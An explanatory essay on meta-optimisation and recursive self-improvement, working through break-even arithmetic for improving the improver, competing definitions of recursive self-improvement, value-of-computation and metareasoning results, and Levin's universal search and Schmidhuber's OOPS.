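# Meta-optimisation and recursive self-improvement: when improving the improver is worth its cost

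## What it means to improve the improver, and when it breaks even

Meta-optimisation means searching for a better way to solve a problem rather than working on the problem itself. A programmer does this by speeding up software before running it, and a factory does it by taking machines out of production for a week to refit them. One can also search for better ways of finding better ways. When a system's improvements increase its own ability to make further improvements, the process is usually called recursive self-improvement. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in 1965, arguing that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) traces how writers have since used that phrase and the terms that succeeded it. The subject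 has become practical because AI companies now use their own models to help build the next ones.

Effort spent on improvement is effort taken from the work, so at every level someone has to ask whether it will come back.

### The levels

Suppose a delivery firm has to plan routes for its vans. This is the base-level problem, the task the firm wants done. The routing program is the solver. The engineers who rewrite the program so that it needs less computing are the improver, a role that a program, a research team or an AI agent could also fill. If the engineers get a profiling tool, which shows them where the program wastes time, the tool makes the improver better, although it doesn't plan routes or speed up code by itself.

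In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI agents, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write the same structure as an equation: X(k+1) = I(k)[X(k); Φ(k)]. Here X(k) is version k of whatever is being improved, Φ(k) is feedback on its performance, and I(k) is the improver, which proposes, tests, selects and applies changes. For the delivery firm, X is the routing program and Φ is the timing results. Improving the improver means putting I in the place of X.

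The engineer Douglas Engelbart divided an organisation's activity into three levels: A is its ordinary work, B improves how people do A, and C improves how they do B. *The ABCs of Organizational Improvement*, from the Doug Engelbart Institute, describes C as "barely a blip on the radar" in most organisations, which Engelbart thought was a mistake. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002), he argued that money put into B comes back through higher productivity in A, but that the marginal return on B eventually falls. A gain at C multiplies the output of B, which multiplies the output of A, and he called the result a kind of compound return.

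The two factors do multiply, but either can be close to one, and the argument omits the cost of C. Engelbart supports it with two examples, early American defence spending on what became the Internet and the industry consortia that developed quality standards, but he gives no measured rate of return for either. The scheme also has no natural top level, because someone could look for better ways to build profiling tools, then for better ways to do that, and so on.

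### The break-even point

Let an improvement cost M, and let it cut the cost of each use from c to c′. After n uses it has saved n(c − c′), so it has paid for itself once

n = M / (c − c′).

The break-even point is the number of uses at which the savings equal the cost of the improvement. Suppose a routing run costs $2 in computing, and $8,000 of engineering cuts this by 30%, to $1.40. Each run then saves 60 cents, so the firm needs about 13,300 runs to get its money back. That takes 27 days at 500 runs a day, but more than three and a half years at ten runs a day.

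The profiling tool costs $5,000 and halves the cost of each such improvement, from $8,000 to $4,000. If the engineers make only one improvement, the firm spends $9,000 with the tool, compared with $8,000 without it. If they make two, it spends $13,000 instead of $16,000, so the tool pays for itself from the second improvement on. The program is used in every routing run, but the tool is used only when engineers improve the program, which happens far less often. A tool for making such tools would be used even less, so each use would have to save a great deal.

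Each successive 30% cut saves less than the one before. The second starts from $1.40 and saves only 42 cents a run, so it would need about 19,000 runs to break even at the old price of $8,000, or about 9,500 with the tool. The third saves 29 cents and needs 13,600 runs even with the tool. The fourth needs 19,400, slightly more than the second would have needed without the tool. Halving the cost of each improvement therefore offsets roughly two rounds of shrinking savings.

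The tool's value is also easy to overstate. Suppose a firm expects 15,000 more runs and can make all its improvements before they start. Without the tool, only the first improvement is worth making, for a profit of $1,000. With it, three are worth making, and the firm spends $17,000, including the tool, to save about $19,700. The tool has added about $1,700 in profit. Multiplying the $4,000 it saves on each improvement by three and subtracting its price gives $7,000, which is too high because the firm would never have paid full price for the second and third improvements.

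Sharing, by contrast, makes it easier to break even. Engelbart noted that even competitors can share C-level work, since it is seldom specific to one company's product. If ten firms split the price of the tool, each pays $500 and is ahead after its first improvement.

### Failure, delay and change

The calculation so far assumes that the engineering works. If it succeeds with probability p, the expected saving per run shrinks to p(c − c′), and the break-even point becomes M / [p(c − c′)]. With a 50% chance of success, the routing firm needs about 26,700 runs to break even. It can reduce that number considerably by detecting failure early. If a trial exposes a bad idea after $2,000, the average attempt costs $5,000 and the firm needs about 16,700 runs.

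The break-even calculation depends heavily on the evaluator, the test or score that decides whether to keep a proposed improvement. Suppose the evaluator measures only computing cost, and the new program saves 60 cents per run by planning slightly longer routes that burn 60 cents more fuel. The measured saving is still 60 cents, but no number of runs will repay the $8,000.

The risk of failure when improving the improver lowers the expected return in the same way. A profiling tool with a 50% chance of working saves an expected $2,000 per improvement and pays for itself from the third improvement on. Failed attempts by the engineers, however, strengthen the case for the tool, because it halves the cost of those attempts too.

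Delay pushes back the break-even point in two ways. First, the firm keeps paying the old price while the engineers work. If the job takes 60 days at 500 runs a day, 30,000 runs go by before the savings start, so the firm breaks even 43,300 runs after it decides to spend. Second, the outlay incurs interest. At ten runs a day the improvement saves about $2,190 a year, and interest at 10% a year moves the break-even point from 13,300 runs to roughly 16,500. At three runs a day the yearly saving is $657, less than the $800 of interest on the original outlay, so the improvement never pays for itself.

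People respond to delay as well. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a study of one firm's attempt to improve two of its core processes, found that success depended critically on how the lag between investment and visible reward interacted with managers' beliefs about the causes of poor performance. One firm is weak evidence for a general law, but the same trap could arise in the delivery business. The engineers' work on improvements lowers this month's output, while the savings appear in next year's accounts, so a manager who reads only the monthly figures sees a team that has slowed down.

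The problem itself may also change. If the firm buys electric vans that must stop to charge, the faster program becomes useless, and if this happens before run 13,300, the firm has lost money. Suppose instead that the change is equally likely at every run and comes after 20,000 runs on average. The expected savings then reach $8,000 only after about 22,000 runs. If the average is 13,300 runs or fewer, they never reach it. A steady risk of obsolescence has the same effect as an interest rate. A tool one level up is more exposed to this risk, because two rounds of work must finish before any van benefits.

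Progress elsewhere can also delay break-even. If the price of computing halves, a run costs $1 and the 30% cut saves 30 cents. The improvement works as well as before, but it now takes 26,700 runs to repay its cost.

### Better solvers, better improvers and acceleration

A faster routing program is a better solver, but it doesn't help engineers speed up the next program. A profiling tool does, so it gives a firm a better improver and more improvements per dollar. A better improver doesn't necessarily mean that improvement will keep speeding up. People arguing about AI often move from one of these claims to the next without justification.

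On a 1992 slide included in *Boosting Collective IQ* (1994), Engelbart described the return from improving A as a step increment and the return from improving B as a first derivative. Better work is a one-off gain, while better improvement raises the rate at which gains arrive, though growth remains linear. The Doug Engelbart Institute goes further and promises that C can move an organisation onto an exponential curve. This requires the results of C to keep flowing back into C, as Engelbart intended, but one would have to measure how strongly that happens.

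In *Recursion Magic* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that what matters is "reinvestable improvement", the kind that goes into tools for making still better tools. A computer that solves hard integrals is a great help to someone with integrals to solve, but few of those gains go back into making computers. The routing program can feed back only through money. Every 13,300 runs save enough to pay for another $8,000 of engineering, which buys more of the same improver.

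Feedback can also stop after one round. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler produces instructions that run fast. When an optimising compiler compiles its own source code, the result is a faster compiler. But the faster compiler makes the same translations as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared this to buying a single bond. By contrast, if an investor holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest, the holdings grow as $100,000 × e^(0.04t), because the reinvested interest also earns interest.

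Even the bondholder's money grows at a constant 4% a year, so it is not accelerating in the sense that matters here. Yudkowsky told the economist Robin Hanson in the comments that "recursion" is not the same as accelerating growth, and that a process that feeds back into itself can stall if its output is flat or bounded. Hanson answered that it was still an open question which AI systems would have the stronger kind of feedback. Eighteen years later, that question is still close to the centre of the dispute.

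*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the strong claim as self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computing power used to train models). This depends on whether the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If a laboratory's models take twelve months to double in efficiency and then nine months to double again, but its staff and computing budget also double, the added inputs may explain the entire speed-up.

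It is hard to show that an improver has become better. As Liu and colleagues point out, an AI agent's score may rise after each round of changes while all the gains come from the same fixed update procedure. The natural check is to give the old and new improvers the same starting program and budget, and see which improves the program more.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" for all three claims. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sorted these uses. Some people apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, and METR's examples include Elon Musk, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and the forum LessWrong. Others reserve it for fully autonomous AI development, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

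Some people in policy use the wide sense. The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is close to it, but also requires that the improved version make the next improvements and that the gains compound. The problem with the wide sense is that it excludes so little. People use computers to design computers, and Cunningham and colleagues remark that almost any technology in history has contributed to its own improvement.

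*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor. It distinguishes this from "compounding efficiency gains", a scenario in which AI does most of the development work but people still choose directions and judge results. According to Cunningham's survey, Clark has elsewhere called the two "maximalist" and "prosaic" versions of the same thing, so even one writer's usage varies.

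The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert sets the strictest test in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. The loop must be closed, each generation must bring bigger improvements than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert expects friction to prevent all three conditions from holding. One researcher can get a lot out of three or four AI agents, but few could find useful work for thirty or forty, and similar agents tend to produce similar ideas. He therefore expects "lossy" self-improvement, in which models become central to building models but friction keeps progress closer to linear than explosive.

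OpenAI has used "recursive self-improvement" in several senses in less than a year and a half. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) equated the term with "fully automated AI R&D" and gave two ways to recognise it. One was a superhuman research agent. The other was a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This second test measures speed, so a company could in principle meet it with people still in charge. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objected that OpenAI had never defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" is. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) was reporting "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, by which it meant that AI accelerates AI development. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026)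 described "progress toward" it and a "full" version still to come, while people continued to set the research priorities. Recursive self-improvement had therefore begun under the June definition, but not under the 2025 definition of full automation.

A smaller disagreement is about the word "self". Another forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and build different, better systems, from a "hard" version, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. The distinction matters little for the economics, as long as the next system is a better improver.

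Automation and acceleration can each happen without the other. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if good ideas get scarcer or some other input runs short. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Cunningham's survey, uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can just barely keep a field going without people. A laboratory at that point could run without its staff, but it would make slower progress if it dismissed them. Conversely, self-sustaining acceleration requires the number of researchers to stay fixed, but that number can be large.

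"Intelligence explosion" is a stronger term still. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time, which can happen in equations but which no physical system could sustain for long. Growth that keeps accelerating does not necessarily meet this definition, because growth rates can rise without limit and still be finite at every moment.

METR's researchers gave up on "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term. It is less problematic as a broad name for improvement that feeds back into the ability to improve, if the strength of the feedback is stated separately and "self-sustaining acceleration" is reserved for the strong case. Uplift, the factor by which using AI raises a researcher's output, is different from both. If uplift rises from one to two and stays there, the laboratory has a better improver and works at twice the pace, but the pace does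 not keep rising.

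## The problem of solving a problem efficiently, and how much effort it deserves

The break-even calculation requires knowing how much effort an improvement takes and how much it will save, but someone who hasn't found the improvement yet knows neither. Finding it is a second problem, and people can waste effort on that too. Much of the early theory comes from computer scientists who studied a small, exact version of this problem, in which a program can use part of its running time to look for a better way to use the rest.

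### A tower of solvers

Dietterich and Bennett, in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, begin with the crudest kind of solver, a generate-and-test program. Its generator produces every candidate answer, and its test rejects the wrong ones. Such programs are easy to write but slow. A programmer can speed one up by moving a condition from the test into the generator, so that the program never produces the candidates the condition would have rejected. Dietterich and Bennett call this test incorporation.

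Dietterich and Bennett's example is the task of finding all pairs of full brothers in a database that records people's sex and parents. Full brothers are two different males, x and y, who share two different parents, m and f. The naive solver generates every combination of four people and tests each one. Dietterich and Bennett give no counts, but the gains are easy to estimate. Suppose the database holds 1,000 people, half of them male, with two recorded parents each and three children to a family.

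| What the generator produces | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Any x, y, m and f | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Only males as x | 500,000,000,000 |
| Only parents of x as f | 1,000,000,000 |
| Only parents of x as m | 2,000,000 |
| Each pair of different parents once | 500,000 |
| Only children of f as y | 1,500 |

For the fifth row, the program keeps a list of the parents of x found so far and pairs each new parent with the earlier ones, instead of generating m and f separately and then testing that they differ. This works only if the database never lists the same parent twice. After the last step, the test still has to check that y is male, that y is a child of m, and that x and y are different people.

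Test incorporation can't produce every good algorithm, because the test may lack useful knowledge. The brothers test requires two shared parents, but it doesn't include the fact that people have exactly two. A programmer who knows this can drop the list of parents and let the program stop looking once it has found two. The test may also be impossible to take apart. A perfect combination safe either opens or stays shut, so a thief who can't see inside has to try every combination.

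In this example a person improves the solver. Dietterich and Bennett next give that job to a second program, the improver. The most general improver would generate all possible programs and keep the fastest one that gives the right answers. Nobody can build it, because checking that two programs always give the same answers would involve solving the halting problem, which is to work out, for any program, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in all cases. A workable improver instead looks for conditions it can move from the test to the generator, moves the most useful one, and repeats until none are left.

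This improver does not account for its own running time. Dietterich and Bennett call it a compulsive optimiser because it would keep looking for the fastest solver even if the search took longer than running the slow one. They name the improver an "incorporation problem solver" (IPS), and their remedy is a third program, the meta-IPS, which modifies the improver to minimise the total time spent running the improver and then the solver.

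They illustrate this with a search for a number in a sorted list. The naive solver tries positions one after another. An unrestrained improver could read the list, find the number, and write a new solver that only prints the answer. No solver could be faster, but the improver would already have searched the list, so the two programs together would do no less work. The meta-IPS therefore counts every entry that the improver reads. Each reading shows whether the number is at that position, before it or after it, so the improver can narrow the range that the solver has to search. Reading the middle entry leaves the smallest range in the worst case. The result is binary search, which needs at most ten readings for a list of 1,000 numbers. Going through the list from the start takes about 500 on average if the number is there.

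Dietterich and Bennett worked this out by reasoning about what a good meta-IPS would do, not by running a program that discovered binary search. Their derivation also leaves out the time the meta-IPS would need to devise binary search, which would surely be longer than a computer takes to read 1,000 numbers. Devising the algorithm for one search of one list would therefore take more time than it saved, but the effort is worthwhile because the same algorithm works on every sorted list afterwards.

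One could add a fourth program to keep the meta-IPS from using too many resources, and then a fifth. Dietterich and Bennett describe an infinite tower of such programs, each of which improves the combined performance of everything below it. The tower is impossible to build because it never ends and because every level above the lowest would have to solve the halting problem. But one can build just the first few levels, which they compare to approximating an infinite series by adding up its first few terms. They had found no example that needed anything above the meta-IPS.

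A finished program often contains none of the upper levels. Binary search runs without an improver because its designers did that work beforehand, but this makes it less flexible. A program that guesses a hidden number from the replies "too high" and "too low" can't use a hint that the number is even unless someone changes the program. Dietterich and Bennett conclude that every real system will receive some knowledge it can't exploit.

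The solver, the improver and the meta-IPS correspond roughly to Engelbart's levels A, B and C. But Engelbart wanted C mainly to make B more productive, while the meta-IPS must also shut down the improver when it uses more resources than it saves. An organisation needs this check too, since a department whose only job is improvement has little reason to stop.

### Choosing a method

In a 1983 Stanford report, *The Utility of Meta-Level Effort*, Jeffrey Rosenschein and Vineet Singh modelled a system that has to choose among several methods of solving a problem. When they counted the effort of choosing a method as well as the effort of running it, there was an optimal amount of effort to spend on choosing.

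An invented case shows how such an optimum arises. Suppose a program has a large stock of methods, and their running times on a given problem are spread evenly between 0 and 100 seconds. A method picked blindly takes 50 seconds on average. The program can find out exactly how long a method would take, but each such check costs two seconds. If it checks n methods and runs the fastest of them, the average total in seconds is

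2n + 100/(n + 1).

Six checks give the shortest total time, 26.3 seconds, of which the program spends 12 choosing a method and about 14 running it. With 20 checks the total is 44.8 seconds, and with 23 or more, picking a method blindly would be faster.

The program can improve on 26.3 seconds by deciding after each check whether to make another. Suppose the fastest method so far takes b seconds. The next one is faster with probability b/100, and when it is, it saves b/2 seconds on average. Another check therefore saves b²/200 seconds on average, which exceeds the two seconds the check takes only if b is above 20. So the program should accept the first method it finds that runs in 20 seconds or less. On average it spends ten seconds on five checks and another ten running the method, for a total of 20 seconds. If each check took eight seconds, the program should accept the first method that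 runs in 40 seconds or less, and if each took more than 12.5 seconds, it shouldn't check at all.

### What a computation is worth

The difference between b²/200 and the two-second cost is a simple case of what Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald called the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states their definition as the expected improvement in a decision from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the computing. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop computing and act. The idea goes back to the 1960s, according to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014). In 1968, three years after describing the intelligence explosion, I. J. Good proposed using it to control the search for chess moves.

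A computation has value only if it might change a decision. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances in each case. The third option has a known value. Finding out the exact value of A or B subtracts 0.2 from the payoff.

Suppose the known option is worth 1, which is also the best average available without checking. If the program checks B, half the time it gets 1.75, and otherwise it can fall back on the known option. The average is 1.375, or 1.175 after subtracting 0.2 for the check. The best plan is to check A as well if B turns out badly, which raises the net average to 1.2, or 0.2 more than acting at once.

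Now suppose the known option is worth 0. Checking B and then acting is useless, because the program would choose B whatever it found. Even if B turns out to be worth only 0.25, it is better than the known option and A's average, which are both 0. The program should check A instead, which gains 0.05. A and B are the same as before, so the value of a computation depends on the alternatives.

Many Go programs choose which moves to simulate by a method called UCT, which borrows its mathematics from the problem of playing slot machines. Trying a poor option on a slot machine costs money, but simulating a bad move usually takes only as much computing as simulating a good one, so UCT avoids unpromising moves more than it should. It also has no rule for when to stop simulating. Hay and colleagues designed rules based on the value of computation, which did better than the slot-machine rules in tests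 on both one-off choices and Go.

They also proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations is never more than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the case with the large stock of methods, perfect information would save at most 50 seconds and each check takes two, so the optimal policy can average at most 25 checks, and it actually uses five.

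On average, an optimal program spends no more time on a decision than the decision is worth, but it can exceed that limit in a particular case. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Whenever simulations of the uncertain option have produced equal numbers of successes and failures, the program's estimate of that option is back where it began. The time already spent cannot be recovered, so if one more simulation was worthwhile at the start, it is still worthwhile now. The program can therefore keep simulating for any length of time, although very long runs are extremely unlikely.

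Calculating these values exactly usually takes too much computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) reports that Russell and Wefald considered the optimal sequence of computations intractable, and that later programs looked only one computation ahead. This shortcut misses computations that are worthwhile only in combination. For example, when the known option is worth 0, checking B appears to lose 0.2, but its actual value is about 0.01, because if B turns out badly, it then makes sense to check A. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever looking one step ahead favours more computing, the optimal policy also computes, so these programs may stop too early but never too late.

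### Dividing time between planning and execution

Planning can make a solver faster, whereas choosing among methods leaves the methods unchanged. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, asked how a program should divide its time between planning a solution and carrying it out. In their model, the program also chooses the total time, with a penalty for delay.

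They begin with a program that can only decide when to stop. Their motivating case is a doctor who needs a diagnosis while the patient's condition gets worse. Suppose the answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds, where a perfect answer is worth 1 and k measures how quickly the answer improves. Each second of delay costs c. The program should stop when another second adds less value than it costs, which happens at

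t = ln(k/c)/k.

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the best stopping time is 9.16 seconds. By then the answer has 60% of its full value, and the net value after subtracting the penalty for delay is 0.23. Waiting for a 99% answer would take 46 seconds and give a net value of about −0.85. If c doubles to 0.08, the best stopping time drops to 2.23 seconds and the net value to 0.02. If c is as large as k, it isn't worth starting.

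Horvitz and Breese then add planning. Suppose that m seconds of planning raise k from its starting value k₀ to k₀ + lm, where l measures how effective the planning is. The program has to produce an answer worth a fraction f of the full value in as little total time as possible. Let W stand for −ln(1 − f), which measures the size of the job. Execution then takes W/(k₀ + lm) seconds, and the total is lowest when

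(k₀ + lm)² = lW.

For an answer worth 90% of the full value, W is about 2.3. With k₀ = 0.1 and no planning, the program takes 23 seconds. If l = 0.05, the total time is shortest with 4.8 seconds of planning, followed by 6.8 seconds of execution, for a total of 11.6. Planning for 25 seconds would bring the total to 26.7, longer than with no planning. A faster solver gains less from planning. With k₀ = 0.4, the job would take 5.8 seconds without planning, and any planning at the same l would make it take longer.

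The condition implies that planning never takes more than half of the total time. Its share was 41% in the 90% case, and it approaches one half as the job grows. This limit assumes that every second of planning adds the same amount to k. If k rises only with the square root of planning time, the limit is one third.

The condition also covers a plan used for many problems, since they add up to one larger job. If the plan works for 100 problems of the same kind, W is 100 times as large, and the best planning time rises from 4.8 seconds to 66, which is less than a second per problem. Each problem then takes 1.3 seconds in total instead of 11.6. The best planning time therefore grows roughly as the square root of the number of uses once that number is large.

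Horvitz and Breese chose these curves because they are plausible and easy to solve. They didn't measure the curves in this paper, and a program that misjudges l will plan for the wrong length of time. But the exact curve doesn't change the general rule, which is to plan until one more second of planning saves only one second of execution.

### Deciding how long to decide

A program that stops checking at 20 seconds has to work out that limit, which takes time that the calculations above left out. Horvitz and Breese include this time in their stopping example, as a fixed 0.01 seconds. That figure can be so small because their formulas have simple solutions and they assume that the program already knows k and c.

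In other cases, deciding when to stop computing can itself take a lot of computation. Hay and colleagues study a choice between a known option and an uncertain one that a program can simulate, where each simulation either succeeds or fails. If a success is worth 1 and each simulation subtracts c from the payoff, the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, but working out that policy takes time proportional to 1/c². When c is 0.001, the program will run at most 247 simulations, but it may need about a million steps to work out when to stop. That much calculation is reasonable if each simulation is a costly experiment, but absurd if a simulation takes only a few steps of computing.

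Economists met the same difficulty when they tried to model people for whom thinking takes effort. Conlisk's *Why Bounded Rationality?* calls the original problem P and uses F for the operation of expanding a problem to include the effort of deliberating about it. For the program with many methods, P is to find the fastest method, F(P) is to decide how many methods to check, and F(F(P)) is to decide how long to spend working out how many to check. The sequence never ends, and the economist Leif Johansen concluded that "at some point a decision must be taken on intuitive grounds".

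Stopping the regress at F(P) still leaves a problem. Few economic models include the time and effort that thinking takes. Those that do often assume that people who can't find the best action still find the best amount of thinking to do, which William Baumol and Richard Quandt called "optimal imperfection". Conlisk asks why someone who can't solve P should be able to solve F(P), which is often harder. For example, one can find the fastest of several methods just by comparing them, but working out how many to compare requires probability theory.

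*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) offered a mathematical answer. In one of its examples, a person can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a particular 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The person has all the information needed to determine whether the number is prime, but may not know what that information implies. Besides taking either bet, the person could try to calculate the answer, or could first buy a book of algorithms. Each new option brings uncertainty about how well it would work, so there are further options for reducing that uncertainty.

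Lipman proved that the list stops growing if one extends it far enough, reaching a fixed point, a set of options that already contains every available way of resolving the uncertainty about those options. The list may have to extend beyond an ordinary infinite sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on, although under stronger assumptions an ordinary sequence is enough. At the fixed point there is no higher level left to consider, and the person chooses whatever looks best. Lipman concludes that an economist can assume an optimal choice of procedure without contradicting the idea that people's reasoning is limited.

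The result is less useful to someone who has to make a decision. Lipman shows that a fixed point exists but not how to construct it, and takes the person's perceptions as given, however mistaken they are. Only the economist building the model goes through the sequence, not the person being modelled. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, doubts that these limits describe any problem people face, because the effort needed to solve each further level grows rapidly while the benefits soon shrink. This objection counts against using the fixed point to describe how people or programs think, though it doesn't affect the proof.

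### Ways to stop the regress

The simplest reply is to stop at a fixed level. Conlisk advises economists to study P and F(P) and leave out the rest, at least at first, because the later problems seem "overly convoluted". The philosopher Jon Elster also recommended stopping at some level and settling for a good enough action. Thorstad agrees that people should stop somewhere but thinks Elster assumed what he needed to argue for. Settling for "good enough" requires a standard and an order in which to look at the options, and one could deliberate about both.

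The case with many methods suggests what the missing argument might look like. If the program accepts any method that runs within t seconds, its average total is t/2 + 200/t seconds. The best threshold is 20 seconds, but a threshold of 30 adds only 1.7 seconds to the total, and a threshold of 10 or 40 adds five. So if a quick guess is within a factor of two of the best threshold, working out the exact value can save at most five seconds. A mistake about how long to spend on *that* calculation matters even less, provided the program caps the time it spends there. The possible saving shrinks at each level, and soon it is less than the time needed to think about it.

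This argument holds only if the first guess is reasonable. A program that kept searching until it found a two-second method would take 101 seconds on average, twice as long as if it had picked blindly, much like Dietterich and Bennett's compulsive optimiser. The argument also assumes that the threshold is used for only one problem. If the program uses the same threshold a million times, the 1.7 seconds add up to 19 days, and a careful calculation is well worth doing. The right place to stop therefore depends, like the break-even point, on how often one will use the result.

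Even a sound decision to stop will sometimes lead to a bad answer. Thorstad discusses a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In experiments, people take longer over such puzzles, and feel less sure of their answers, than over similar puzzles without a tempting wrong answer, which suggests that they notice the risk of error. A person could avoid all such mistakes only by working everything out in full, which would take far more effort than avoiding the mistakes is worth. Thorstad therefore judges the decision to trust quick reasoning separately from the reasoning and the answer. The decision can be right even if the reasoning is poor and the answer wrong. Similarly, one bad result doesn't show that a program stopped too early. One would have to see how its stopping rule performs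 over many problems.

Another reply is to learn a policy in advance. *Learning to select computations* treats thinking as a decision problem in which the states are the program's current beliefs, the actions are the computations it could do next, and each computation carries a penalty. A program can then learn from practice problems which computations tend to be worthwhile, and apply what it has learned with little further computation. In the conference version of the paper, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) tested the method on when to stop computing, how to divide computing among competing options, and planning. The learned policies were close to optimal on all three. In a simulated emergency, the method was still useful after they counted the time it spent choosing computations.

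Learning moves most of the effort to a time before the problem arrives, when delay may matter less. Someone still has to decide how long to train the program, and training is worthwhile only if enough similar problems follow. Conlisk makes a related point that people who adjust their habits through experience might come to give a kind of problem the right amount of thought, but only if that amount stays the same from one problem to the next, the problems remain hard enough that thinking takes significant effort, and the habits actually settle at that amount. When the problems change, a learned policy can be badly wrong, and the error may not be detectable from the policy itself.

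The last reply is to replace the separate programs at each level with a single program that has one budget, which it can spend on the task, on improving its method for the task, or on improving how it looks for improvements. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile, works this way. This avoids the need for a tower of programs, but the program still has to start with some procedure it hasn't examined, and the time it spends examining that procedure comes out of the same budget. Similarly, in Lipman's model, no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, even at the fixed point.

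## Programs that search for better programs, and the proved limits

Nobody can build Dietterich and Bennett's most general improver, because it would have to check whether any two programs always give the same answers. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a way to avoid this for a large class of problems by checking the answers instead of the programs.

### Universal search

Levin's universal search suits problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Factoring a large number is hard, for example, but proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them together. The method runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of l bits about 2^(−l) of the running time. It checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one.

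*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) explains that if some program of length l would solve the problem in t steps, including the check, the search takes at most about 2^l × t steps. This bound holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, even though nobody knows in advance which one that is.

The search can take up to 2^n times as long as running the best program, where n is that program's length in bits. If the best program runs in a millisecond, the search takes up to about a second when the program is 10 bits long and about 17 minutes when it is 20 bits long. At 50 bits, the length of about six characters of ordinary text, the search could take 36,000 years.

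The same program can be 20 bits long in one programming language and 10 in another, because the second language has a short name for something that takes longer to express in the first. Prior knowledge about a kind of problem can therefore be built into the language, and saving ten bits this way cuts the search from 17 minutes to a second. If a programmer needs an eight-hour day to design the language, the time saved makes up for it after 28 such problems. Conversely, as Levin (2022) points out in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, each wasted bit doubles the search time.

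Computer scientists usually ignore this factor because it doesn't grow with the size of the problem. In their terms, universal search is as fast as any other method "up to a constant". Levin questions the common assumption that the constant must be enormous. He points out that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees but can prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which suggests that they contain some efficient, general way of guessing. This is weak evidence about search from scratch, because mathematicians start with years of training and centuries of earlier work, which supply many bits of information. Levin leaves open the formal question of whether every algorithm for a problem of this kind can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of cases.

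Prior knowledge can also be wrong. The programs' shares of running time can't total more than 100%, so a language that makes some programs shorter has to make others longer. A cautious designer would give half the time to the new language and half to the old one. The search would then take two seconds instead of 17 minutes if the new language saves ten bits, and 35 minutes if it is useless.

People can hedge in this way without searching all programs. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (Schmidhuber, 2004) gives the example of a planning program that can use either of two standard search methods, one of which may run out of fast memory and slow down by a factor of 10,000. Running both at once takes at most about twice as long as running the faster one.

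### Reusing old solutions

Universal search reuses nothing it found on earlier problems. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) extends it to a series of problems and stores each program that succeeds. On a new problem, OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent successful one, and the other half on programs that start afresh, though these can also call stored programs or edit copies of them. An extension of the last program needs testing only on the new problem, because the stored part can't change and already solves the earlier ones. If the aim is a single program for the whole series, OOPS has to test fresh programs on every problem so far.

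If the old solutions are useless, the half of the time spent extending them is wasted, so the search takes twice as long as it would have without them. OOPS also loses time for two reasons unrelated to reuse. The time a search will take isn't known in advance, so OOPS starts with a short limit and doubles it after each failure, and it has to undo each failed program's changes to the computer's memory. An earlier version of Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* allows a factor of two for each of these three losses, which makes OOPS about eight times slower than an ideal search with the same starting preferences.

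A factor of two in search time is equivalent to one bit of program length, so reusing stored programs reduces search time if it makes the new solution more than one bit shorter.

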